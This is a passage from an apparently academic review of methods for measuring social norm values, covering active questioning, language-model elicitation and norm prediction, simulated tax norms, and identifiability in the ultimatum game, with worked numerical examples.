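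While the simulated people's preferences stayed the same, both active programs always beat random questions. The researchers then made some of the simulated people switch partway through to relying only on the fact that had mattered most to them. Some participants in the repeated kidney experiments seem to have changed similarly. When the cases had five facts and the change came after ten questions, the information-gain program was beating random questions again within about ten more. When there were ten facts and the change came after 20 or 30 questions, both active programs did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes worse. They had chosen their later questions based on answers that no longer held.

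A wrong model of how people decide also reduced the advantage. The programs modelled people as adding up weighted facts, but some of the simulated people followed if-then rules, such as favouring anyone over 50 regardless of exact age. With few facts per case, the active programs were about as accurate as random questions, or less accurate. With many facts, the information-gain program was only slightly better, and only after 30 questions. This matters for the ultimatum game program, which relies entirely on an assumed formula. Keswani and colleagues also cite work showing that data chosen to suit one model may be less useful for training another. A researcher who later rejects the formula may therefore find her collected answers less useful than a random set would have been.

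Random error was less of a problem when it affected only the final choice, where it mostly changed close decisions. In that case, the information-gain program pulled ahead after as few as 20 questions. But when the weights people gave to the facts varied between questions, it was ahead only if the variation was small. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend first finding out how stable people's answers are, then using active learning cautiously for moral questions.

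Some tests on data from real people have also been disappointing. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) used a survey in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six energy policies for a Dutch municipality, and 876 of them gave written reasons. The researchers, two of whom also worked on the 2020 simulations, estimated how each person ranked five moral values, once from the points and once from the reasons. Their program then chose the people whose two rankings differed most and checked whether it had interpreted their reasons correctly. The researchers simulated this check using labels that annotators had already given to the reasons, so nobody answered a new question.

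Choosing people this way was no better than choosing them at random. The program tended to pick people who had written very little. Someone who gives one short reason leaves most values tied, and a ranking full of ties differs a lot from almost any other, so the apparent conflict was often just missing information.

The reasons themselves were more useful. When Liscio and colleagues combined them with the points, their estimates matched human evaluators' judgments 2.64 times as often as estimates from the points alone. This figure covers only the comparisons on which the two evaluators agreed, less than half of those both judged. Still, it suggests that asking why someone made a choice may help more than carefully selecting whom to ask.

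In a newer test, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares selecting pairs of responses by uncertainty with selecting them at random when training language models on people's preferences, and finds that random selection is hard to beat. One possible reason is that a well-trained model already produces varied and relevant responses, so a random pair is informative too. The same may be true of questions about norms if the researcher has already drawn up a sensible list. Active selection helps more when most of the possible questions are useless, as in the search for a responder's limit, where a claim of 50 or 990 would reveal almost nothing.

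### Letting a language model ask

The methods so far choose from questions of a fixed form, but a language model can also write new ones. A researcher studying robots in queues may not think to ask about a customer in a wheelchair or a parent with a pushchair, but a language model could. It could also follow up when someone says the right distance depends on how crowded the shop is.

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with 388 people, who each spent up to five minutes explaining their preferences. Some wrote a paragraph on their own. Others answered questions from GPT-4, which either invented cases for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions or asked open-ended ones. The topics were which articles they would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.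 Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgments from what they had written.

The questions about bread show how a conversation can test the limits of a rule. One participant approved of stealing to feed a starving child. The model then generated a question about someone who could afford the bread but found the shop closed. The participant disapproved of stealing in that case because breaking in would damage the shop.

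Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than people's own paragraphs on all three topics, although the difference for bread could be due to chance. Participants also found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less. Questions may work better because people don't foresee the cases that matter when they write. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

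This evidence is only indirectly about norm values. The bread questions asked for people's own views, so they measured first-order beliefs, and the answers contained no quantity. The email task came closer, because when the model asked whether to limit the length of the username and domain parts of an address, one participant set a maximum of 128 characters for each. An engineer could ask about stopping distances in the same way, and could also ask what most other people would accept, but the experiment doesn't show how accurate the answers would be.

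Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to ask informative questions, whereas Choudhury and colleagues have the model calculate which question is best. The model lists possible answers to the overall problem, discards any that conflict with what the person has said, writes several candidate questions and asks the one with the highest expected information gain. Discarding conflicting answers was necessary because even a strong model such as GPT-4o often suggested possibilities that earlier answers had ruled out. In games of 20 Questions, the full method succeeded 37.4 percentage points more often than simply telling the model to ask good questions. It also improved film recommendations. But unlike a film buff, who usually knows what she likes, a shopper who has never queued behind a robot may have no settled view for the questions to uncover.

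Another approach is to train the model to ask better questions. The questioner in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) learned to start with broad topics and move to details. Such a questioner might first ask whether people mind sharing a queue with the robot at all, and later ask how many centimetres away it should stay.

A conversation may also change the views it is meant to measure. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short chats with a chatbot tuned to persuade changed people's moral judgments, and that the effect lasted at least two weeks. Researchers would be unlikely to use such a chatbot to measure a norm, but a neutral one may also have some influence.

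In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) randomly assigned 200 American adults either to discuss someone else's dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, or to read a fixed text that the same models had helped produce. The researchers told the models not to recommend a decision or argue for any value, but people who had chatted still gave more weight afterwards to personal interests, such as achievement and power, relative to their duties and concern for others. The shift was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, and had almost disappeared by the next task.

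Li and colleagues looked for such an effect and found none. People whom GPT-4 had questioned judged the new cases much as others did. But each combination of topic and method had only 20 to 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a shift of the size that Rahman and colleagues found. The two experiments also measured different things, since Rahman and colleagues asked about broad moral values and Li and colleagues about particular cases.

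In the ultimatum game, a shift towards personal interests would probably raise a proposer's preferred claim, at least for a while. A program that chatted with her and then asked for her next claim could mistake the higher claim for her normal preference. Her view of what others consider normal might change less, though neither experiment tested this. A researcher can reduce the risk of this mistake by asking for her preferred claim before the conversation and again a day or two later.

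## Setting norms without asking about them

Asking questions takes people's time, and a long conversation may change the views a researcher wants to measure. Two approaches avoid questions about the norm. In one, people say only which moral values matter to them, and a computer searches for the norm values that best serve those moral values. In the other, a language model predicts how people would answer questions about the norm.

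### Computing a norm value from a goal

Computing a norm value makes most sense when people know what they want from a norm but can't tell which number would achieve it. Someone who wants a more equal society may not know whether to tax the second-richest fifth at 25% or 35%. *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) computes such numbers for a simulated society.

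The society has 200 members, who start with random amounts of wealth between 0 and 100 and fall into five equal groups from poorest to richest. Ten of them always try to evade tax. Four norms apply at every step, and together they leave twelve numbers open:

1. Each wealth group pays a certain percentage of its wealth in tax (five numbers).
2. The collected money grows by 5%, and each group gets back a certain share of it (five numbers).
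3. The authorities catch an evader with a certain probability, at most 50%.
4. A caught evader pays the tax plus a fine.

To compare candidate numbers, Montes and Sierra need a measure of how well the resulting society serves a moral value. They call this alignment, and it runs from −1 to 1. For equality they use the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything:

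alignment with equality = 1 − 2 × Gini index

A genetic algorithm searches for the twelve numbers. It starts with random sets, scores each one, blends the best into new sets and repeats. Each score is an average over 500 simulated histories of ten steps each, because chance affects who starts rich and which evaders get caught.

The first norm sets the tax rates, and the best ones for equality, from the poorest group to the richest, were 20%, 29%, 26%, 35% and 27%. Someone in the fourth group with 70 therefore pays 24.5, and gets about 20 back under the second norm. The table shows a rough calculation of the first step that ignores evaders and assumes everyone in a group owns the group's average. The last column uses the numbers the search found for fairness.

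| Wealth group | Average at the start | After one step, equality norms | After one step, fairness norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 10 | 23 | 13 |
| Second | 30 | 38 | 54 |
| Middle | 50 | 51 | 92 |
| Fourth | 70 | 65 | 54 |
| Richest | 90 | 76 | 44 |

Alignment starts at about 0.33, with wealth uniformly distributed between 0 and 100, and reaches 0.95 after ten steps under the equality norms, which corresponds to a Gini index of 0.025. Montes and Sierra also calculate how much each norm contributes by averaging the improvement from adding it to every combination of the others. The tax rates account for 0.50 of the 0.62 rise, and the other three norms contribute very little.

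The individual rates may be less meaningful than their precision suggests, because other combinations might score nearly as well. The richest group pays a lower rate than the group below it, which equality doesn't obviously require, but the second norm compensates by returning only 13% of the money to the richest.

### When the measure or the simulation is wrong

Montes and Sierra's second moral value is fairness, which they measure by how many evaders end up in the poorest fifth:

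alignment with fairness = 2 × (share of evaders in the poorest group) − 1

The best norms reach 0.93, so about 96% of evaders end up in the poorest group. The tax rates are 1%, 30%, 37%, 72% and 66%, and most of the money goes to the middle groups. The poorest group pays almost nothing and gets almost nothing back, so neither an evader who falls into it nor an honest person who started there can climb out. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that these norms impoverish law-abiding citizens too, but their formula gives no weight to that. Someone who said in a survey that she valued fairness probably didn't mean this outcome.

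The two moral values also conflict. The equality norms score −0.28 on fairness, because only about 36% of evaders end up in the poorest group. The fairness norms score 0.60 on equality. The search needs a ranking or weights from people, perhaps learned from their comparisons, to determine how much of one value to give up for the other.

People also have to supply the list of norms, the range of each number and a model of how the population will respond. In this simulation exactly ten people evade tax whether the rate is 1% or 72%, and nobody works less or moves away. If real people responded to high rates, the best numbers would be different.

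A wrong model of behaviour would cause the same trouble in the ultimatum game. Suppose every proposer has a preferred claim of 700 and a value weight of 0.5, and the goal is an equal split. A search over norm values from 0 to 1000 would return 300:

0.5 × 700 + 0.5 × 300 = 500

The search picks a claim of 300 because it offsets the proposers' greed, whether or not anyone in the group thinks 300 is normal. This claim works only if the proposers come to accept it as the norm. If their value weight is really 0.2, they would claim 380 and give away more than half.

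A computed norm value is therefore a proposal for a norm that people might adopt, and it can be far from the norm they already have. This is a serious fault when a robot joins an ordinary queue, where shoppers already have expectations. It matters less where no norm exists yet, such as for how many delivery robots may use a pavement at once. The program searches through possible norms without asking anyone, unlike in search-based probing, where it searches for informative questions to put to a person.

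### Choosing among complete norms

Montes and Sierra contrast their method with earlier work that starts from a list of complete norms and picks the best subset. These earlier methods score each norm on how far it promotes each moral value, weighted by the value's importance. Suppose politeness counts twice as much as speed for a delivery robot. A duty to let shoppers with a single item go first might score 0.6 for politeness and −0.5 for speed, giving 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7. A duty to let everyone go first might score 0.8 and −1, giving 0.6. The second duty includes the first, so the method can select only one of them, and it selects the first, which scores higher. With a long list of norms, some of which exclude one another, finding the best set is an integer programming problem, which standard software can solve. An engineer could use this approach to set a number in a norm by listing "stop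 at 80 cm" and "stop at 100 cm" as rival norms.

The scores have to come from somewhere. Researchers tried such a method on the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey, to decide whether three countries should permit divorce and adoption by same-sex couples. The two moral values were religion and permissiveness. Each counted in proportion to the respondents who did, or did not, call religion important in their lives, and each group's opinions of divorce and of same-sex parents supplied the scores. The program permitted both practices in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibited both in Albania. For adoption in Sweden, the calculation was

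0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56

But 31% and 69% are the sizes of the two groups, so 0.56 is just the average opinion of all respondents. Averaging the survey answers would have led to the same decision without using any moral values. The method avoided asking about the norm by using the answers to a very similar question.

### Predicting what people would say

The second approach uses a language model to estimate how people would rate an act. This may be possible without a new survey because the model's training text contains many remarks about who was rude to whom. The approach also needs no goal or simulated society.

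*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or singing on a bus, made by combining 37 behaviours with 15 situations. In January 2023, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of these from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), giving about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers asked four language models to estimate each scenario's average rating five times, and averaged the estimates. They then calculated the mean absolute error, the average distance from the human average, for each model and for each person's own ratings.

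| Model | Mean absolute error | People with a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

Only the models could answer in decimals, but this made little difference. With their estimates rounded to whole numbers, each model still beat at least 96% of people.

A more important difference is that the models predicted an average while the people gave their own judgement. A participant who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus would count as inaccurate, even if they knew that most people disapprove. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), by members of the same group, deals with this problem by comparing six models with 320 people who also estimated averages. The models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme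 answers, as if every act were simply right or wrong, even when asked to estimate an average.

The models tended to make the same mistakes, so agreement among several of them is weak evidence that they are right. In the 2025 study, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. All four rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did, with estimates from 6.11 to 7.53 against a human average of 4.57. They also rated mumbling at the movies too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that films and books make kissing in cinemas look more acceptable than it is, and that the models don't account for mumbling being the considerate way to talk there.

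None of these scenarios contains a quantity, so the models predicted approval, not norm values. An engineer could get a norm value by having a model predict the ratings of several distances or claims and finding where approval ends. As with self-interested raters, a small error in the ratings could change that point a lot. GPT-4.5's average error of 0.68 on the 0–9 scale equals about 0.15 on the scale from −1 to 1 that Krupka and Weber used for the dictator game. If a model rated every gift in their standard game 0.15 too low, the smallest approved gift would rise from $3.53 to $4.01, and if it rated every gift 0.15 too high, the smallest approved gift would fall to $3.03. On a scale of 1000, the highest approved claim could be anywhere from about 600 to 700.

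### Newer models and other countries

The participants in the 2025 study were all American, and newer models have since replaced the four it used. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used GPT-5 and three models from early 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human ratings came from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies. The participants rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 to 2.5, and the models estimated the average rating of each scenario in each society.

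The models underestimated how much societies differ. Their estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the survey averages did. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given act. For the average scenario, the correlation between estimated and measured ratings across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33. It was much higher for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour.

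Within a society, the average error was between 0.68 and 0.93 on this five-point range, or 14% to 19% of the scale, compared with 8% to 10% in the American study. The comparison is rough because the scenarios and samples differed. The newer models were not consistently more accurate than GPT-5, though two of them ran without extended reasoning, which may have made them less accurate. Asking in the local language improved the estimates slightly. When the prompt named no society, the models' estimates were closest, or nearly closest, to the ones they gave for the United States.

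The survey also has a weakness, because about 70% of the participants in a typical society were students. But the students' averages were almost the same as the overall averages, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its predictions. A robot maker in Ohio might therefore get a useful first estimate from a language model, but one in Algiers would have much less reason to trust such an estimate, since none of the four models reproduced the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia.

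Even within one country, a model may predict some people's norms better than others'. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) compared 11 models with 100 human annotators and found closer agreement with younger people and those with higher incomes.

In *Same flavours, different taste buds*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2026) predict norms across societies without a language model. They use how much moral concern an act causes, what kind of concern it is, and how sensitive each society is to that kind of concern. These factors explained 76% of the variation in norms about 19 contentious behaviours across 42 societies. The method still requires data about people's moral concerns, and contentious behaviours may be easier to predict than everyday ones such as reading a newspaper.

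### Agreement on open-ended dilemmas

Ratings leave out much of what people do with norms, such as finding a way round a conflict. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish radio programme in which a panel, usually of three guests, advises listeners. Some dilemmas involve a quantity, as when an expectant mother with divorced parents wants to rotate Christmas among three households, but her boyfriend objects that his parents would get only one Christmas in three.

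The researchers gave language models the dilemmas with no sign that it was a test. Another model then extracted the actions that each answer recommended or advised against, and Google's Gemma 3 matched them with the panel's. Gemma 3 was also one of the models under test, so the researchers can't rule out that it favoured its own answers. The matching produced two scores:

stated agreement = matches with the same advice / all actions proposed by both sides
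explicit agreement = matches with the same advice / all matches

Suppose a model and the panel each mention eight actions. Five of the actions match, and the model and panel give the same advice on four of those five. Stated agreement is 4/16 = 0.25 and explicit agreement is 4/5 = 0.80, so the average is 0.525.

The five ranked models had averages between 0.484 and 0.568. The best was Mistral Small 3.2, a fairly small model that gave shorter and vaguer advice than its larger relative. If each action matches at most one other, stated agreement can't exceed 0.5 even for identical answers, so a perfect average would be 0.75, and an average near 0.5 doesn't mean agreement on half the cases. The results include no score for a second human panel, which would show how much agreement to expect between Danes.

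Kostiuk and colleagues caution that the programme favours dilemmas that are entertaining and that guests may avoid giving controversial advice on air. They checked most steps of the procedure against human judgement, but not the final scores. The study is better evidence that models and people suggest overlapping solutions than that a model can replace the panel. For the Christmas dilemma, one model suggested dividing the day between the two families, an option that would not appear on a questionnaire about how many Christmases each family may claim.

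### Consent and change

The main objection to using predictions is that the people who will live with the norm haven't agreed to it. The Americans who rated singing on a bus in 2023 were not deciding what a machine should enforce. Someone who rated it inappropriate might still object to a bus that announces the offence over its loudspeaker. An ordinary survey doesn't obtain consent either, unless it explains how engineers will use the answers, but it at least gives people a chance to refuse, which predictions and computed norms do not.

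Predictions can also be out of date. The survey of 90 societies found that everyday norms have become more permissive over time. All four models in the 2026 study rated behaviour as less acceptable, on average, than the participants did. Older, stricter text in the training data might be one cause, though the study doesn't establish this. Sudden changes are a greater problem. A model trained on text from 2019 would have had little basis to predict how far apart British shoppers expected one another to stand during the first lockdown. If robots everywhere then kept to the predicted distance, people might get used to it, and later surveys would seem to confirm the prediction.

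Defenders can reply that researchers could use predictions to choose which questions to ask people. In the dictator game, a model with the error calculated above would still place the point where approval ends between about $3 and $4, so a researcher could ask about two or three gifts instead of eleven. She could use the time saved to survey more people or to ask whether they want a machine to enforce the limit at all.

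The 2026 comparison with 320 people supports this use. Individual people estimated norms much less accurately than the models, but their mistakes differed, so averaging their estimates removed much of the error. Averaging the estimates of several models helped little because the models made the same mistakes. Combined human and model estimates were substantially more accurate than either alone.

A researcher who asks only about cases where the models' predictions are uncertain would miss mistakes that all the models make. For example, all four models were wrong in the same direction about kissing at the movies. The researcher should therefore also ask about some randomly chosen cases, and repeat those questions from time to time to see whether the norm has changed.

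## How the width of the permitted range affects uniqueness

Search-based and counterfactual probing both change a proposer's norm value indirectly, through a reply that the program gives her or asks her to imagine. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also tried a more direct method, in which the profiling agent sets the norm value itself and the simulated proposer makes the claim her formula gives for that value.

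This direct setting differs from direct judgement, in which a person tells the researcher what the norm is. Here the program chooses the norm value, and the proposer never states one. The unknowns are the proposer's own weights, di (how much more she values wealth than fairness) and the value weight w. The method therefore would not help an engineer find out how much it is normal to claim.

When the program could pick any norm value from 0 to 1000 and interact with each proposer up to 20 times, an average of 97% of cases ended with a single best combination. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues then tried a range of 500 to 1000, which they call more realistic. If the program had first observed fewer than six rounds, the share of cases with a unique solution was between those of the two probing methods. From six rounds on, it was slightly higher than for search-based probing, which reached 86.7%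 after ten rounds. Narrowing the range therefore seems to have lowered the share by about ten percentage points and removed most of the advantage over search-based probing.

The paper doesn't explain why 500 to 1000 is more realistic. A possible reason is that none of the simulated proposers in the model would choose to claim less than half based on their moral values alone, and those whose claims keep failing lower their norm value towards 500. The paper also doesn't report how many interactions direct setting needed on average, so it's unclear whether it needed fewer than either probing method.

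### Why distant norm values help

Three descriptions of a proposer all predict a claim of 660 when the norm value is 600. They predict different claims at any other norm value, and the differences grow with distance from 600.

| Norm value | Weight 0.6, prefers 700 | Weight 0.5, prefers 720 | Weight 0.3, prefers 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 | 360 | 240 |
| 500 | 620 | 610 | 590 |
| 600 | 660 | 660 | 660 |
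| 800 | 740 | 760 | 800 |
| 1000 | 820 | 860 | 940 |

Suppose the program sets the norm value to 600 and then to 800, and the proposer claims 660 and then 740. Her claim rises by 80 when the norm value rises by 200, and this slope is the weight she gives the norm:

1 − w = (740 − 660) / (800 − 600) = 0.4

Her value weight is therefore 0.6. The norm contributes 0.4 × 600 = 240 to her claim of 660, and her own preference contributes the other 420, so her preferred claim is 420 / 0.6 = 700.

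If claims could be fractions, norm values of 600 and 601 would do just as well, since she would claim 660 and 660.4. But the simulated proposers round to whole numbers, so each claim may be off by half a unit and the difference between two claims by a whole unit. Dividing by the gap between the norm values gives the largest possible error in the weight:

largest error in w = 1 / gap

In the earlier example, the norm value changed by 20 after the first search reply. With a gap of that size, the error in the weight can be as large as 0.05, so any weight from 0.55 to 0.65 might fit. The norm value changed by 250 after the first counterfactual question. With that gap, the error is at most 0.004, and the only weight left on the program's grid of hundredths is 0.60.

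The bound also helps explain why watching left so many cases ambiguous. After ten rounds, the norm values in the data had a standard deviation of 36.1. Norm values one standard deviation above and below the average are about 72 apart, which allows an error of 0.014 in the weight, slightly too much to distinguish 0.60 from 0.61.

Changing a norm's value serves the same purpose here as changing the environment does when researchers infer rewards from behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two environments are typically enough to determine the rewards, except for a constant that doesn't affect any choice. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) requires the two environments to be different enough, and suggests that a researcher could also watch one person adapt to a changing environment.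 Direct setting does something similar with a proposer.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate ambiguity about rewards that experiments can remove from ambiguity that they can't. No experiment can distinguish two sets of rewards that lead to the same behaviour in every environment, but Amin and Singh regard most such differences as superficial, like counting in dollars or cents. They prove that an experimenter who can create any environment can remove all the other ambiguity with a small number of experiments. If the experimenter has to choose from a fixed list of environments, some of that other ambiguity may remain, and Amin and Singh show only that repeatedly picking the most informative environment comes close to the best that the list allows.

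### What rounding doesn't explain

The bound on the rounding error doesn't explain the drop from 97%. Norm values of 500 and 1000 limit the error in the weight to 0.002, well below the grid step of 0.01, and any gap above 200 leaves only one weight on the grid. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues don't discuss the cause of the drop, so the explanations below are a reconstruction from their formulas.

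Some of the ambiguity probably comes from people who give their moral values little weight. Even if the program has the exact weight w, rounding leaves an error of up to 0.5/w in the preferred claim. This limit is less than 1 for a weight of 0.6, but 10 for a weight of 0.05. Neighbouring values of di produce preferred claims only about 2 to 5 apart. At a weight of 0, all 192 values of di fit equally well at every norm value.

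Proposers with a weight of 0 may account for most of the 3% of cases that stayed ambiguous with the full range, because no norm value can reveal their di. The paper's settings for di and w were probably swapped. If so, the weights have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and about 2.3% of them fall below 0. A simulation that replaced negative weights with 0 would then give about 2.3% of proposers a weight of 0. With the settings as printed, about 70% of weights would be negative, and if they were replaced with 0, it would be impossible for 97% of cases to be unambiguous.

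By Amin and Singh's standard, a program doesn't need to know the preferred claim of someone with a weight of 0, because that preference doesn't affect anything she does in the game. That is reasonable if the program only has to predict her claims. An assistant meant to act on her moral values would still need to know whether she would rather have an equal split.

But the same kinds of people presumably took part in both tests, so low weights alone can't explain the difference between the two ranges. The choice of norm values might, but the paper gives no rule for picking them. If the program picked at random, two norm values would be more than 200 apart 64% of the time in the full range, but only 36% of the time in the narrower one. After 20 picks, at least two values would almost certainly be that far apart in either range. The paper mentions the limit of 20 interactions only for the full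 range, so the program may have made fewer picks in the narrower one.

The exact norm values tried can matter as much as the distance between them. For example, two proposers might both have a weight of 0.2 but prefer claims of 700 and 702. At a norm value of 600, their claims are 620 and 620.4, which both round to 620. At 603, they are 622.4 and 622.8, which round to 622 and 623. A program that used only multiples of 100 would never distinguish these proposers, however wide its range. If the weight were 0.05, about one norm value in ten would distinguish them, so 20 random picks would do so about 88% of the time and five picks about 41%. A narrower range could therefore have left more cases ambiguous if it led the program to try fewer distinct norm values. Rerunning the simulation with several picking rules would test this.

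*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) treats both problems more generally. It measures how strongly behaviour in each environment responds to each aspect of a person's rewards. If behaviour responds weakly, the learner needs many demonstrations, and if it doesn't respond at all, no amount of data from that environment will help. The paper's program first tries every available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the rewards, then picks the environment that would reveal most about whatever is still uncertain. In the paper's experiments, this took up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods. A profiling agent could pick norm values in the same way.

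### When the norm tolerates a range of behaviour

So far, a wide range has helped. A wide latitude, meaning a wide span of behaviour that the group tolerates, has the opposite effect.

Suppose a camera records 1,000 queuing shoppers who each stop between 80 and 110 cm behind the person in front, and nobody reacts. One more shopper stops at 50 cm and gets a glare. Another leaves 190 cm, and someone asks whether she is in the queue. If people always react to a breach of the norm and never react otherwise, the closest tolerated distance is between 50 and 80 cm, and the furthest is between 110 and 190 cm.

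Another thousand shoppers at 80 to 110 cm would change neither interval, but one shopper who stopped at 65 cm without a reaction would narrow the lower interval to between 50 and 65 cm. The observer learns about an edge of the permitted range only from behaviour near it, which is rare because most people avoid distances that might draw a glare.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study a related problem with rewards in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They assume several imperfect people demonstrate a task, and they keep every reward function consistent with how far each person is said to fall short of the best performance. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set or leave it unchanged, and they work out exactly when it shrinks. Similarly, in the queue example, the shopper at 65 cm shrinks the set of possible limits, but the second thousand shoppers leave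 it unchanged.

An interval may be all that a robot needs. If it keeps 80 cm away, it stays within the norm wherever in the interval the lower edge lies, and at worst stands 30 cm further back than it has to. A single estimate at the midpoint, 65 cm, would look more precise but could put the robot 15 cm too close. The interval is a bigger problem where space is short, as in a crowded lift. There, someone has to test the distances in between, at the risk of annoying the passengers, or ask people to rate them, as Jackson did. Samuelson, Quinones and Miyashiro applied Jackson's model to choices in a resource dilemma, where each person's choices affect a shared resource, in *Structural Characteristics of Norms in Resource Dilemmas*.

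Latitude also causes trouble for direct setting, because the ultimatum-game model treats the norm as a single target that always moves the claim toward it. Suppose the norm is an upper limit that has no effect on a proposer who wants to claim less. With a weight of 0.6 and a preferred claim of 700, she still claims 660 when the limit is 600. But when the program sets the limit to 800, she claims 700 instead of the 740 the model predicts. The program would then calculate a weight of 0.8 and a preferred claim of 675, both wrong. If it compared limits of 800 and 900, it would find no change in her claim and calculate that she ignores norms.

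Only limits below 700 reveal anything about such a proposer's weight. A limit of 500 or more would never constrain someone who prefers an equal split, so a program restricted to values from 500 to 1000 could not find her weight. This would be a good reason to allow norm values below 500, but it can't explain the simulated results, because the simulated proposers followed a single target.

### Extreme norms and real people

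People's claims also vary for reasons other than rounding, such as mood or a change of mind, and this makes norm values that are far apart more useful. Suppose a person's claims at any one norm value have a standard deviation of 50. A researcher wants to estimate that person's weight with a standard error of 0.05, and divides the claims equally between two norm values.

| Norm values | Gap | Claims needed |
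|---|---|---|
| 600 and 800 | 200 | 100 |
| 500 and 1000 | 500 | 16 |
| 0 and 1000 | 1000 | 4 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of claims needed. *Representative and Efficient Designs* (McClelland, 1999) makes the same argument about studies of expert judgement, which estimate how heavily someone weighs each piece of information. Extreme cases reveal the most about that weight, and cases in the middle may reveal nothing. Cases drawn at random from everyday life are mostly near the middle, so an expert has to judge many more of them, possibly more than she has time for.

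However, McClelland warns that efficient designs encourage researchers to use absurd cases. For example, the most informative applicants for learning how an admissions committee weighs test scores against grades would be one with a perfect test score and a grade average of zero, and one with the reverse. He writes that unreasonably extreme cases produce arbitrary judgments and make experts dismiss the task as irrelevant. His essay is informal and gives no data on this point, but the psychologist Egon Brunswik had a similar concern decades earlier. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes Brunswik's advice to avoid presenting too many improbable cases, or any that don't occur in people's environment. Otherwise, the results may not apply outside the laboratory.

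A norm value of 0 is a case of this kind. The program can assign it to a simulated proposer, but a researcher would have to persuade a real one that people here normally claim nothing and give a stranger the whole sum. She has probably never met such a group and may not believe that one exists. She might also doubt a less extreme number. Suppose her norm value is 600, and the researcher tells her that most people claim 800, but she only half believes it and moves to 700. With a weight of 0.6 and a preferred claim of 700, she claims 660 before and 700 afterwards. Those are the same two claims as in the example with an upper limit, so the program would again calculate a weight of 0.8. The answer would be unique, but it would describe someone who cares half as much about the norm as she does.

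Using only the two ends of the range would also hide whether the relationship is a straight line, as McClelland points out. If the proposer treats any norm above 700 as 700, she claims 620 at a norm value of 500 and 700 at 1000, which implies a weight of 0.84. A straight line between those claims predicts 660 at 750, but she would claim 700. A few questions about norm values in the middle would reveal the problem, though they add little to the estimate of the slope.

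McClelland recommends keeping cases within plausible limits, or using mostly ordinary cases and adding a few plausible extremes. In the human ultimatum games that Cooper and Dutcher pooled, first-round claims averaged 562 with a standard deviation of 129, so norm values of 440 and 690 should seem believable to most players. The gap of 250 between them is wide enough to deal with rounding. But with the invented variation in claims, the researcher would need 64 claims from each person, which is more than three games of 20 rounds.

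Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest testing direct setting with better models of human memory and thinking, or in a laboratory. There, the researcher could truthfully tell participants what different earlier groups had claimed, but this would limit her to norms that some group had followed. She could start with groups close to the average and gradually add more unusual ones, until participants' claims stopped changing in proportion to the norm.

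## Whether the answers match what people do

A method can produce a unique answer that is wrong, as with the proposer who only half believed what the researcher told her about other people's claims. Simulated proposers can't expose this kind of mistake, because they always follow the formula. Researchers can sometimes detect it by comparing the measured norm with real behaviour, since a well-measured norm should help predict what people do.

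### Five ways of asking about the same gifts

Huffman, Kohno and colleagues compared five ways of measuring a norm in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (2025). They recruited 751 Americans online, balanced by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person rated all eleven actions in either the standard dictator game, where the first player can only give money, or the bully version, where the first player can also take it away.

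All five groups used Krupka and Weber's four labels. One group judged how socially appropriate each action was. Two groups guessed the first group's most common rating. The last two played Krupka and Weber's matching game, in which people guess the most common rating among everyone doing the same task. In each pair, only one group could earn a $2 bonus for a correct guess.

The table covers the five outcomes in which the first player ends up with more money than the second. The averages follow from the paper's regression estimates.

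| Task | Average rating, giving | Average rating, taking | Gap | Wrong answers per person when asked how to do the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judgement | −0.25 | −0.68 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Guessing the judges' ratings, paid | −0.28 | −0.64 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
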